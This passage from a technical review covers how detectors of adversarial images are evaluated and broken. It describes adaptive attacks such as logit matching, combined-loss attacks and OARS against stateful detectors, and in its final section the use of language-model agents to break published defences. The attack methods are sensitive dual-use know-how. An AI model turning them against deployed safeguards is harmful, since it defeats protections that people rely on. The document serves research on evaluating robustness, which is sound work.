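If a paper reports a false-positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, a reader can convert them into the claim they imply. An image fails the definition only if the classifier gets the unaltered version wrong, the detector rejects the unaltered version, or the detector accepts an adversarial version. Adding up the three rates may count some images twice, so

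robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − classification error − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts. Raghuram and colleagues, for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% classification error, 20% false positives and at most 19% false negatives, which implies at least 56%. The inequality holds only if the false-negative rate covers the worst case. Papers measure it with particular attacks, so the result states what a paper claims and not what it has established. An AUC on its own cannot be converted at all.

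### How many alarms are false

The false-positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs. It then raises about 50 false alarms (999 × 0.05) for every real attack. Even if it catches every attack, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

Wan and Yang designed their detector with this problem in mind, and it rejected 27 of 100,000 normal images. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.27 false alarms per attack, so nearly four alarms in five would be real. At one attack per million inputs, it would raise 270 false alarms per attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. False alarms are easier to tolerate if someone only has to retake a photograph than if a person has to review every rejected upload.

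### Ten detectors and one combined function

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise adversarial examples, three used principal components, two used other statistical tests, and two checked whether the classification stayed the same after blurring or random changes to the network.

Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Metzen and colleagues' detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from their stronger L2 attack and rejected 28% of clean images. Li and Li's detector put each image through a series of tests and rejected it if it failed any of them. When Carlini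 and Wagner trained this detector on their attack, it rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

They then attacked the detectors directly. The defence by Grosse and colleagues had caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST by attackers who did not know about it, but none by attackers who did. It is an ordinary classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, so they could use the standard L2 attack unchanged.

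Gong and colleagues kept the detector separate from the classifier, so Carlini and Wagner had to join the two. Let z(1), …, z(K) be the classifier's logits and D(x) the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects x. They defined a new classifier with K + 1 classes:

G(x)ᵢ = z(i) for i ≤ K, and G(x)ₖ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ z(j)

Suppose the two highest logits are 8 and 5. If D(x) = 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12 and wins, so the input is rejected. If D(x) = −0.5, the extra class scores 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the class with a logit of 8 wins. An attack that makes G output a chosen wrong class therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector. The standard L2 attack on G succeeded on 100% of MNIST images. Its alterations had an average length of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector. The detector had caught 98% of attacks that did not take it into account.

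The multiplication keeps the detector's part of G on roughly the same scale as the logits. Otherwise no value of the L2 attack's constant c would work well, because the function the attack optimises would vary over several orders of magnitude.

This problem appeared with a detector by Feinman and colleagues, which runs the network about 30 times with random parts switched off and rejects inputs whose predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first put this variation into G, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the attack's failure to calculating the variation from probabilities instead of logits. They then sampled several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and summed the attack loss over them. An image that every copy assigns to the same wrong class shows little variation, so the detector accepts it. This attack succeeded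 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to catch 60% of adversarial examples from an attacker who knew about it.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 raised the average L2 distortion about fivefold, to 1.1. They judged the changes imperceptible, but 1.1 is more than twice the now customary L2 budget of 0.5. The detector might have shown some robustness within that budget, although these were targeted attacks, which need larger changes than untargeted ones. Most of the other detectors added little or no robustness against attacks designed to evade them.

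### Why ordinary attacks leave traces

Many detectors look for a property that adversarial examples from existing attacks share. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues, assumes that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than clean images. It adds random noise to the image many times and measures how far the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit falls on average. If any gap falls by more than a threshold, it rejects the image. Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

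Tramèr and colleagues split the test into its two parts, the gap without noise and the average gap with noise. The following invented numbers show how different attacks fail it:

| Input | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Smallest change that works | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 32 | 8 |

PGD maximises the loss, so it produces examples with unusually high confidence. An attack that minimises the change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the original class. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EOT, which averages the gradient over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable, but the objective still favours excessive confidence, so the examples remain easy to spot.

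An attacker is free to aim for ordinary confidence instead. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

so that the altered image x′ had nearly the same logits as a normal image of the wrong class. This *logit matching* fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% in a more expensive version with ten sources of noise. When they averaged the logit-matching objective over the noise with EOT, the attack still fooled the classifier every time and the detection rate fell to 0%. The detector was then more likely to reject a clean image than an adversarial one.

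Roth and colleagues found real traces, but these came from the objectives of particular attacks. Logit matching may be harder against an adversarially trained classifier, because its logits are difficult to steer towards those of another image. Tramèr and colleagues left that combination as an open question.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's 2022 paper proves that, ignoring computing time, detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget. If a detector has a certain robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of ε, one can build a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be the easier task.

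The classifier receives an image x̂, which may be adversarial, and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. If there is no such image, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a test image x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

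- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
- If the detector rejects x̂ and the search finds an accepted image x′, the distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector is robust over that whole distance, so its label for x′ is also correct.
- The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

The classifier is therefore correct on x̂ in every case. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

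A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled image within ε/2. If x and x̂ are at most ε apart, some image lies within ε/2 of both, so an accepted x̂ must have the same label as x. This is practical with a certified classifier, since the detector can reject every input that the certificate does not cover. This lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images without a certificate.

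The classifier built from a detector is too slow to use, because searching near an image for a point that a neural network detector accepts is an intractable optimisation problem. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Miller and colleagues claimed the equivalent of 75% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that is true, their detector can be used to construct a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, whereas the best known classifier had 30%.

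Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any known at the time. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The exceptions were *The Odds are Odd* and an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues. The examples below include both, along with feature squeezing, the early detector by Xu, Evans and Qi:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claim, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
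|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Failing the check is a reason to doubt a claim, but a claim that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for the detector. *The Odds are Odd* passed the check, although logit matching had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

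Even a failed check does not refute a defence's claim, because the implied classifier is slow and unlimited computing time might make much more robust classifiers possible. Tramèr considers this unlikely. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images, which other work suggests takes more data rather than more computation. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training, although nobody has proved that it cannot help.

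Among certified defences, a classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector reached a similar 37% at twice that distance, 8/255. This supports the factor of two as a rule of thumb, but the theorem is less informative here because an unlimited search could certify any robust classifier.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as every norm does. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which doesn't obey it. Even without the proof, a large enough attack budget can make a robustness claim implausible. Raghuram and colleagues tested an MNIST detector at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace one digit with another.

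### Detectors from late 2026

Most recent papers on detectors include attacks that take account of the detector, but these attacks vary greatly in how well they test it. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks, but its headline figures come from attacks that optimised only the classifier's error. Its detector consists of three small scoring networks and a linear test, all of which read CLIP's internal features. An attacker could differentiate through all of these parts and attack them together with the classifier, much as Carlini and Wagner did. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to "the tested classifier-targeted attacks", and anyone quoting the detection rate should state the same restriction.

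*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that also protects CLIP. It compares each image with 70 general text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns in the similarities. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on PGD examples had an AUC of about 99% against PGD with one version of CLIP. In a separate comparison where the attacks included optimisation against the detector, the AUC was 82.4% under PGD and averaged 79.3% over three attacks. The paper doesn't specify the objective these attacks optimised, so readers can't judge how much further a better one would lower the AUC.

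*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which adapts a detector trained for one network to another, states the objective explicitly. The attacks maximise the classification loss minus the detector's loss for calling the image clean, with the two weighted equally. Averaged over three datasets and several training conditions, the detector's AUC was 0.877, but its accuracy at its fixed threshold was only 70.8%. The attacks succeeded against the classifier, reducing its accuracy to 9%.

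The attacks may have done too little to evade the detector. More steps should make an attack better at evading detection, but the detector's AUC rose from 0.836 under a one-step attack to 0.874 under 20 steps, 0.885 under 40 and 0.912 under 100. One likely reason is that the classification loss keeps rising after the label is wrong, so a long attack can use its steps to make a wrong answer more confident. The attacks also used different losses and step rules, and the one-step attack may have fooled the classifier less often, so the cause can't be determined from these figures alone. An evaluator could test whether the classification loss is responsible by varying the weights on the loss terms, or by dropping the classification term once the label is wrong.

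The most informative of these evaluations is in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). A fixed classifier predicts a class, and a second network, the verifier, estimates the probability of that class. The system rejects the image if the probability is too low. The verifier trains on examples designed to fool both networks together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector through its own score, checked that every example stayed within the budget, and reported the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted.

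On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier accepted 57.2% of successful PGD attacks while rejecting 5.55% of clean images. Four simpler detectors, which rely on the classifier's confidence or internal features, accepted 98% to 100% of successful attacks aimed at them. Two other gradient attacks on the verifier gave almost the same result as PGD. This agreement makes it less likely that poorly chosen step sizes affected the result, but the three attacks could still share a weakness because they all ended with about 80 steps along gradients through the same two networks.

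These figures allow a rough estimate of robust accuracy with rejection. The classifier is correct on 93% of clean images. The targeted attacks fooled it at least 96.4% of the time, and the verifier accepted 57.2% of the attacks that did. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.93 × (1 − 0.964 × 0.572), or about 42%, before subtracting the clean images that the verifier wrongly rejects. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had about 44% at the same budget without rejecting anything. The claim easily passes Tramèr's check, since the best classifier he listed had 79% at half the budget. But a user would gain little over the standard baseline apart from higher clean accuracy. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the verifier would raise about 130 false alarms for every attack it caught.

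An L2 attack did even better, and the verifier accepted 95.6% of its successes. But the attack's perturbation limit was 3.0, six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so this result is little evidence about small L2 changes.

The paper also tests which parts of the defence matter. Nearly all of the detector's robustness came from training against combined attacks, a form of adversarial training. In one experiment, removing this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing the "activation signatures" in the paper's title, which make training examples resemble the target class inside the network, lowered the share of attacks the verifier accepted from 57.2% to 51.1%, though it also lowered clean accuracy.

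### Detectors that watch for repeated queries

All the detectors discussed so far judge each input separately, whereas a *stateful* detector compares each query with earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea, which relies on the fact that black-box attacks send long runs of very similar images, such as the noisy copies that score-based attacks use to estimate a gradient. In the version that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes, the system stores earlier queries and calculates a new query's average distance to k of them. If the average falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack.

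This protection depends on keeping the model secret. An attacker who has the weights or a good substitute model can run the whole search privately and submit only the final image, so there are no suspicious earlier queries to detect. A stateful detector's score is therefore meaningful in a comparison of defences against query-based attacks, but not in a table of white-box results.

*Blacklight* (2020) stores a short fingerprint of each query so that it can compare queries quickly. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, though they needed thousands to succeed. The paper also simulated attackers who could estimate the gradient perfectly at every query. The system detected all the simulated attacks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on PGD. However, these attackers still sent the intermediate images of their search to the defended system, which an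 attacker with real access to the gradients would not need to do.

Attackers can also make their queries look less alike. The 2019 paper proposed *query blinding*, a general strategy for disguising the sequence. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) presents an attack called OARS, which first sends test queries to infer properties of the defence, such as how different two queries must be to pass. It then keeps later queries different enough to pass while still making progress. Adding OARS to existing black-box attacks raised their success against recent stateful detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within reasonable query budgets.

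The defender could respond by lowering the similarity at which queries are flagged, but ordinary users also send similar images, such as several photographs of the same scene. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analysed this conflict and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. An evaluation of a stateful detector therefore needs false-positive rates from realistic sequences of queries, since a test set of unrelated images will make false alarms look rarer than they are. It also has to state whether detection blocks only the query or the whole account, because an attacker who can keep trying learns something from each rejection.

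*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector that addresses OARS directly. The paper reports that OARS still produces adversarial examples, but has to add so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. It also argues that any other attempt to avoid detection would need similar amounts of noise. If the noise exceeds a stated perturbation budget, the defence has withstood OARS within its threat model. The argument about other attacks is weaker, because OARS is a 2023 attack designed to defeat earlier detectors.

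## How is an adaptive attack built, and can the work be automated?

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is final, using knowledge of how that defence works. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence doesn't make it adaptive, because it targets the earlier defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake in many papers. They suspect that one cause is that researchers describe the attack that finally broke a defence but not how they found it, so they documented their own attempts in full, including the attacks that failed.

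### Thirteen defences from leading conferences

In 2017, almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. To find out how good these tests were, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas and reported results for all thirteen.

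They weakened all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Nearly all the defences had already faced an adaptive attack from their own designers, according to the study, although its case notes mention no such test for three of them. The table shows six of the thirteen on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255 unless stated otherwise:

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, new attack |
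|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each predict one bit of a code for the class | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | Several networks learn to disagree about the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | A network learns to map images close to a fixed point for their class | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
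| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the outputs | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They conclude that designers had the right tools but used them badly.

### From reading the paper to a working attack

Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's paper for reasons why its evaluation might have missed adversarial examples. They then read the code, which sometimes differs from the paper, and form hypotheses about what a successful attack would need. Next they choose a loss that measures success against this defence and a method for optimising it. They run the attack, work out why it fell short and repeat.

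Mixup inference shows how this works. The defence blends the input separately with each of 15 other images, giving the input a weight of 0.6, and averages the network's logits over the blends. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack, but on an adversarially trained network that attack did hardly better than one that ignored the defence. An adaptive attack should normally do much better, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this one was faulty.

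The paper described the attack in two different ways, but the code showed that the designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished alterations. Averaging is unlikely to help much if each run produces a poor alteration. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending step, averaging the gradient over the blends at every step of the attack. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network keeps without the defence.

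PGD is not always the best optimiser. Against the ensemble diversity defence, better PGD settings reduced accuracy from 48% to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then reduced it to 0% with an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

### A consistent loss

A loss is *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the optimiser finds the highest possible value. This problem is separate from gradient masking, which prevents the optimiser from finding high values.

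Asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence by Yin and colleagues, has a detector for each class. The detector for class i gives the input a score h(i), which should be high for ordinary images of that class and low for altered images of other classes. In one version, the system picks the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximised

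L(x′, y) = max{ h(i) : i ≠ y }

where y is the true class. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An alteration that adds 4 to every score raises the loss from 3 to 7, but the true class still wins by 9 to 7. The attack has used part of its perturbation budget and is no closer to success.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class t and maximised its lead instead:

h(t) − max{ h(i) : i ≠ t }

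Adding 4 to every score leaves this loss unchanged. Once t was ahead by a small margin, the attack raised only h(t) so that the system would not reject the image. It targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

In Yin and colleagues' other version, a separate classifier chooses the class, and only that class's detector decides whether to accept the input. Once the classifier was wrong, the designers' attack raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. If the classifier answers "dog" while the attack raises the score for "truck", the loss goes up but the dog detector can still reject the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted the same class in both the classifier and the detector, accuracy fell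 from 30% to 11%.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. Suppose there are two classes, and the networks give the wrong one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The wrong class wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.4, so the loss counts a successful attack as a failure. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's designers had measured 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, which is more than three times as large.

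### Attacking the whole defence with a simple attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend calculating gradients through the entire defence whenever possible. Bafna and colleagues' defence compresses an image to remove large changes to a few pixels. In their tests, compression undid most adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression with software that calculates gradients automatically, then ran an existing attack on the compression and classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

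They also recommend keeping the attack simple, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. Hu and colleagues' detector rejects an input if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the predicted class. A high-confidence adversarial example passes the noise test but takes too many steps to change, while one close to the decision boundary changes quickly but fails the noise test. The designers' own attack added up four loss terms and did little to balance them.

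Tramèr and colleagues did not use a combined loss. They made a high-confidence adversarial example x′ with PGD and searched the straight line between it and the original image x:

x(α) = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x, with α between 0 and 1

If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, the attack moved it towards the original image. If it was too close, the attack moved it away from the original again. This search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

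When a defence has many parts, an attack that accounts for all of them can be hard to keep simple. The attacker can then leave unimportant parts out of the gradient calculation, as long as they test the final images against the full defence.

### A generative classifier with random errors

Li and colleagues' generative classifier has many such parts. An ordinary classifier maps an image directly to a class. This one asks, for each class k, how well the image fits the assumption that it belongs to k. An encoder network draws a random list of numbers, η, that describes the image under that assumption. One decoder tries to rebuild the image from η, and another predicts the label. Four terms make up the score:

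score = −(error in the rebuilt image) − (error in the label) + log p(η) − log q(η)

Here p(η) is the prior probability of η, and q(η) is the probability the encoder assigns it given the image. The system repeats this for ten random draws and combines the ten scores into a logit for class k. The CIFAR-10 version first passes the image through part of VGG, a standard image network. A detector then rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities.

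Standard attacks did badly against this system, even with budgets as large as 0.5 on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of the four terms mattered most, and that an attack on the classifier would need only small adjustments to evade the detector.

More PGD steps and more random draws did not help the attack at first. The attackers then tried random alterations, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The drop came from the classifier's randomness, not from the alterations. Its scores varied so much between runs that it misclassified even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake.

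To find more reliable adversarial examples, they compared the four terms across classes. Three hardly differed between classes, so the fourth, the label error, decided nearly every prediction. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 random draws to reduce noise in the gradient, and tested the resulting examples on the original system with ten draws. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although they had not tried to evade it.

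An attempt to minimise the detector's score directly was slow and failed. What worked was a variant of logit matching that targets an earlier stage of the network. On CIFAR-10, everything after VGG depends only on VGG's output, Φ(x). Tramèr and colleagues therefore took a clean image xₜ of another class and minimised

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖₂²

When the two outputs match closely, the classifier and the detector treat the altered image like the clean one. This attack succeeded every time.

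On MNIST, each adversarial example fooled the classifier in about 90% of runs. The failures might have been due to robustness or to the classifier's own randomness. Tramèr and colleagues then fixed the random draws, which did not affect clean accuracy, and attacks succeeded on every image.

### Error-correcting codes and an idle step

Verma and Swami's defence gives each class a code of zeros and ones. Each of several networks predicts one bit, and the system picks the class whose code is closest to the predictions. As in data transmission, a good code still works when a few bits are wrong, so an attacker should have to fool several networks at once.

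The published results contained a warning sign, because the defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so the classifier can only guess, which would give 10% accuracy with ten classes. Verma and Swami had taken the rapid fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

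The cause was in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system combined the results, took their logarithm and applied the softmax, which begins by exponentiating its inputs. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. In effect, the defence computed log(exp(y)), the redundant function mentioned earlier.

Suppose y is −120. Then exp(y) is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for 32-bit floating point, so the computer stores zero. The slope of log(exp(y)) should be 1, because the chain rule gives exp(y) × 1/exp(y). The computer instead calculates 0 × (1/0), which gives no valid number, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

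Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits. Accuracy fell below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any adversarial example found during a run. These 45 runs per image brought accuracy below 5%, compared with the published 57%.

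### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences keep optimising after training. For every input, they run a short search that changes either the image or the network before classifying. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine of them. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence except its random numbers, and compared each with the same network without the defence. Eight of the nine used a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255:

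| Designers | Published accuracy | Re-measured | Network alone | Running time compared with network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
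| Qian and colleagues | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The comparison with the network alone matters most here. Mao and colleagues' defence still has 58.4% accuracy, but its adversarially trained network is slightly more accurate without the defence and runs 407 times faster. Yoon and colleagues' purifier adds the most, 33.7 points, but an ordinary adversarially trained network is more robust and takes far less compute to run.

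Chen and colleagues made the ninth defence, which adjusts the network's internal values, and argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible. They reported 50% accuracy at the smaller budget of 2/255. Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% with the same type of attack, and 5.6% with BPDA and a better version of PGD.

Some published accuracy figures were too high because of a detail in the AutoAttack software. When an attack fails, the software by default returns the original image. Some designers ran AutoAttack on the network alone and then tested their full defence on the images it returned. The network was already fairly robust, so most attacks failed and most of those images were unaltered. Kang and colleagues' defence scored 60.9% under this procedure. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues tested it on the most damaging altered version found of every image, even if that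 version had not fooled the network alone.

Shi and colleagues' purifier changes the image in several steps before classifying it, so it required a more specialised attack. BPDA would normally use only the gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the final image and all the intermediate ones, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong answer, and ran the attack for 1,000 steps.

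Alfarra and colleagues' defence alters each image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This leaves the prediction unchanged, so the defence cannot correct a wrong one. It does flatten the loss, which weakens attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Under an attack that used only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

No single attack was best against all nine defences, but Croce and colleagues assembled their attacks mostly from existing techniques. The main difficulty was finding the right combination, which suggests a program might be able to search for it.

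### Can a program find the right combination?

Algorithms already do part of an attacker's work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that methods that need little compute, such as PGD, break image defences far more effectively than any human could. Researchers disagree about whether the choices people make before running such a method, including the loss, the approximations and the settings, can also be automated.

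Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would ever be able to evaluate defences comprehensively. Their informal "no free lunch" argument was that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also pointed to AutoAttack, whose designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences they had studied. AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as detectors.

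This argument shows that no fixed attack is enough, but it does not rule out a program that builds a new attack for each defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, wrote one. Their program chooses from three groups of components:

- eight attack algorithms, with settings such as the number of steps and the use of EOT
- loss functions, including targeted and untargeted versions and logit matching
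- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with BPDA

The program first looks for a change to the network that helps the attack. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, using earlier results to choose promising settings. It tests the best 16 on 200 images, then the best four of those on 400 images, and keeps the best one. It repeats the search on the images where that attack failed, until it has a sequence of three attacks. The program uses the modified network only to generate images and checks every generated image against the original defence.

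Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defences, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence needed it. On ten of the defences, the program's success rate was 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. On the other 14, the success rates were similar, and the attacks the program found were typically twice as fast. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the two methods' success rates differed by at most 0.1 points.

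The program sometimes matched or beat attacks designed by experts. Against a defence by Stutz and colleagues that rejects low-confidence inputs, AutoAttack left 77.6% accuracy and the best attack by the defence's designers left 31.6%. The program left 39.5% with three attacks and 26.9% with eight. On Hu and colleagues' detector, it came close to the experts' result, leaving 3.07% compared with 0% for the line search of Tramèr and colleagues.

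Its results also depended heavily on computing time. One test used an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all, which hides the gradient behind sudden jumps. The network kept 63.6% accuracy at 4/255 when each attack had at most three seconds per image, the usual limit, but only 17.7% when the limit was 30 seconds, so an evaluator who stopped at the usual limit would have thought the defence robust. The program is also limited to its list of components, and Yao and colleagues thought that finding truly new attacks could not yet be fully automated.

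### Language models as attackers

A language model that can read papers and write code is not limited to a fixed list of attack components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could break published defences without human help.

The researchers began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then looked for papers with public code and removed near-duplicates by hand, which left 211. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, in which published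 ideas had been rewritten as short, clear exercises.

The model receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. When the researchers simply asked for an attack, every model failed on every defence, even with eight attempts. They had more success with an agent, a model that can run code and react to the results, when they divided its work into four steps:

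1. Run the defence on an image and obtain class probabilities.
2. Make the defence differentiable.
3. Use the gradient in a single-step attack, to check that it points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in March 2025, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. In one failed attempt, the agent bypassed a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not significantly help.

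Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, reported better results a few months later:

| Attacker | Version | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference, July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | Conference, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

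The gap between the columns suggests that messy research code caused much of the difficulty, since the exercises use similar ideas in a cleaner form.

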